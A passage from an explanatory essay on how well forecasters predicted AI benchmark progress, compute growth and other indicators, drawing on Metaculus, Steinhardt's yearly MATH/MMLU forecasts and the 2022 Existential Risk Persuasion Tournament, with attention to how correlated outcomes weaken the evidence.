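He found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also overestimated economic indicators slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Because these errors in opposite directions cancelled out, a series with only benchmark questions would have given a very different impression from one with only computing questions.

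Prieto warns against reading too much into the contrast. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and short-term counts of papers may depend on conference dates. His significance tests also treat questions as independent. If a category had 20 questions with outcomes correlated at 0.3, they would provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are mainly evidence about forecasting in that period.

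The crowd did better than a uniform distribution on about 70% of questions. That rate is compatible with good forecasting, since even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a uniform one only two thirds of the time. The average log score is more worrying, because it was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on Metaculus. A uniform forecast scores zero.

A series of yearly questions shows most clearly how a shared cause can reduce the amount of evidence. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports on forecasts of the best scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. In the first year, both results were far above what forecasters expected. In the second, they were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. Forecasters on Hypermind again put almost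 no probability near the MMLU result.

Steinhardt cautions that the second year provides only two data points. They may amount to less than two independent data points, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a fine-tuned version of it set the MATH record. Anyone who expected a model that strong would have forecast both results well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the series as evidence that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a lasting difference between the groups.

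The largest comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it had 169 participants and that 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

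| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the experts would have given all four together about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, and the ratio would be 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. Better language models contributed to all four results, so the lower ratio is probably closer to the truth.

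Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32. The actual figure was 0.01. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields.

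Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't outperform trend extrapolation.

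These studies found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the early 2020s, but their findings are not independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's series and the 2022 tournament, and the results depended on the same few generations of models. Later evidence is mixed. Cotra overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025, while the expert panel's 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon were very probably too low.

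*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the results gave little reason to favour either the worried or the unworried forecasters. But the 38 questions, many with shared causes, measured each person's accuracy too imprecisely to reveal a modest correlation. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.
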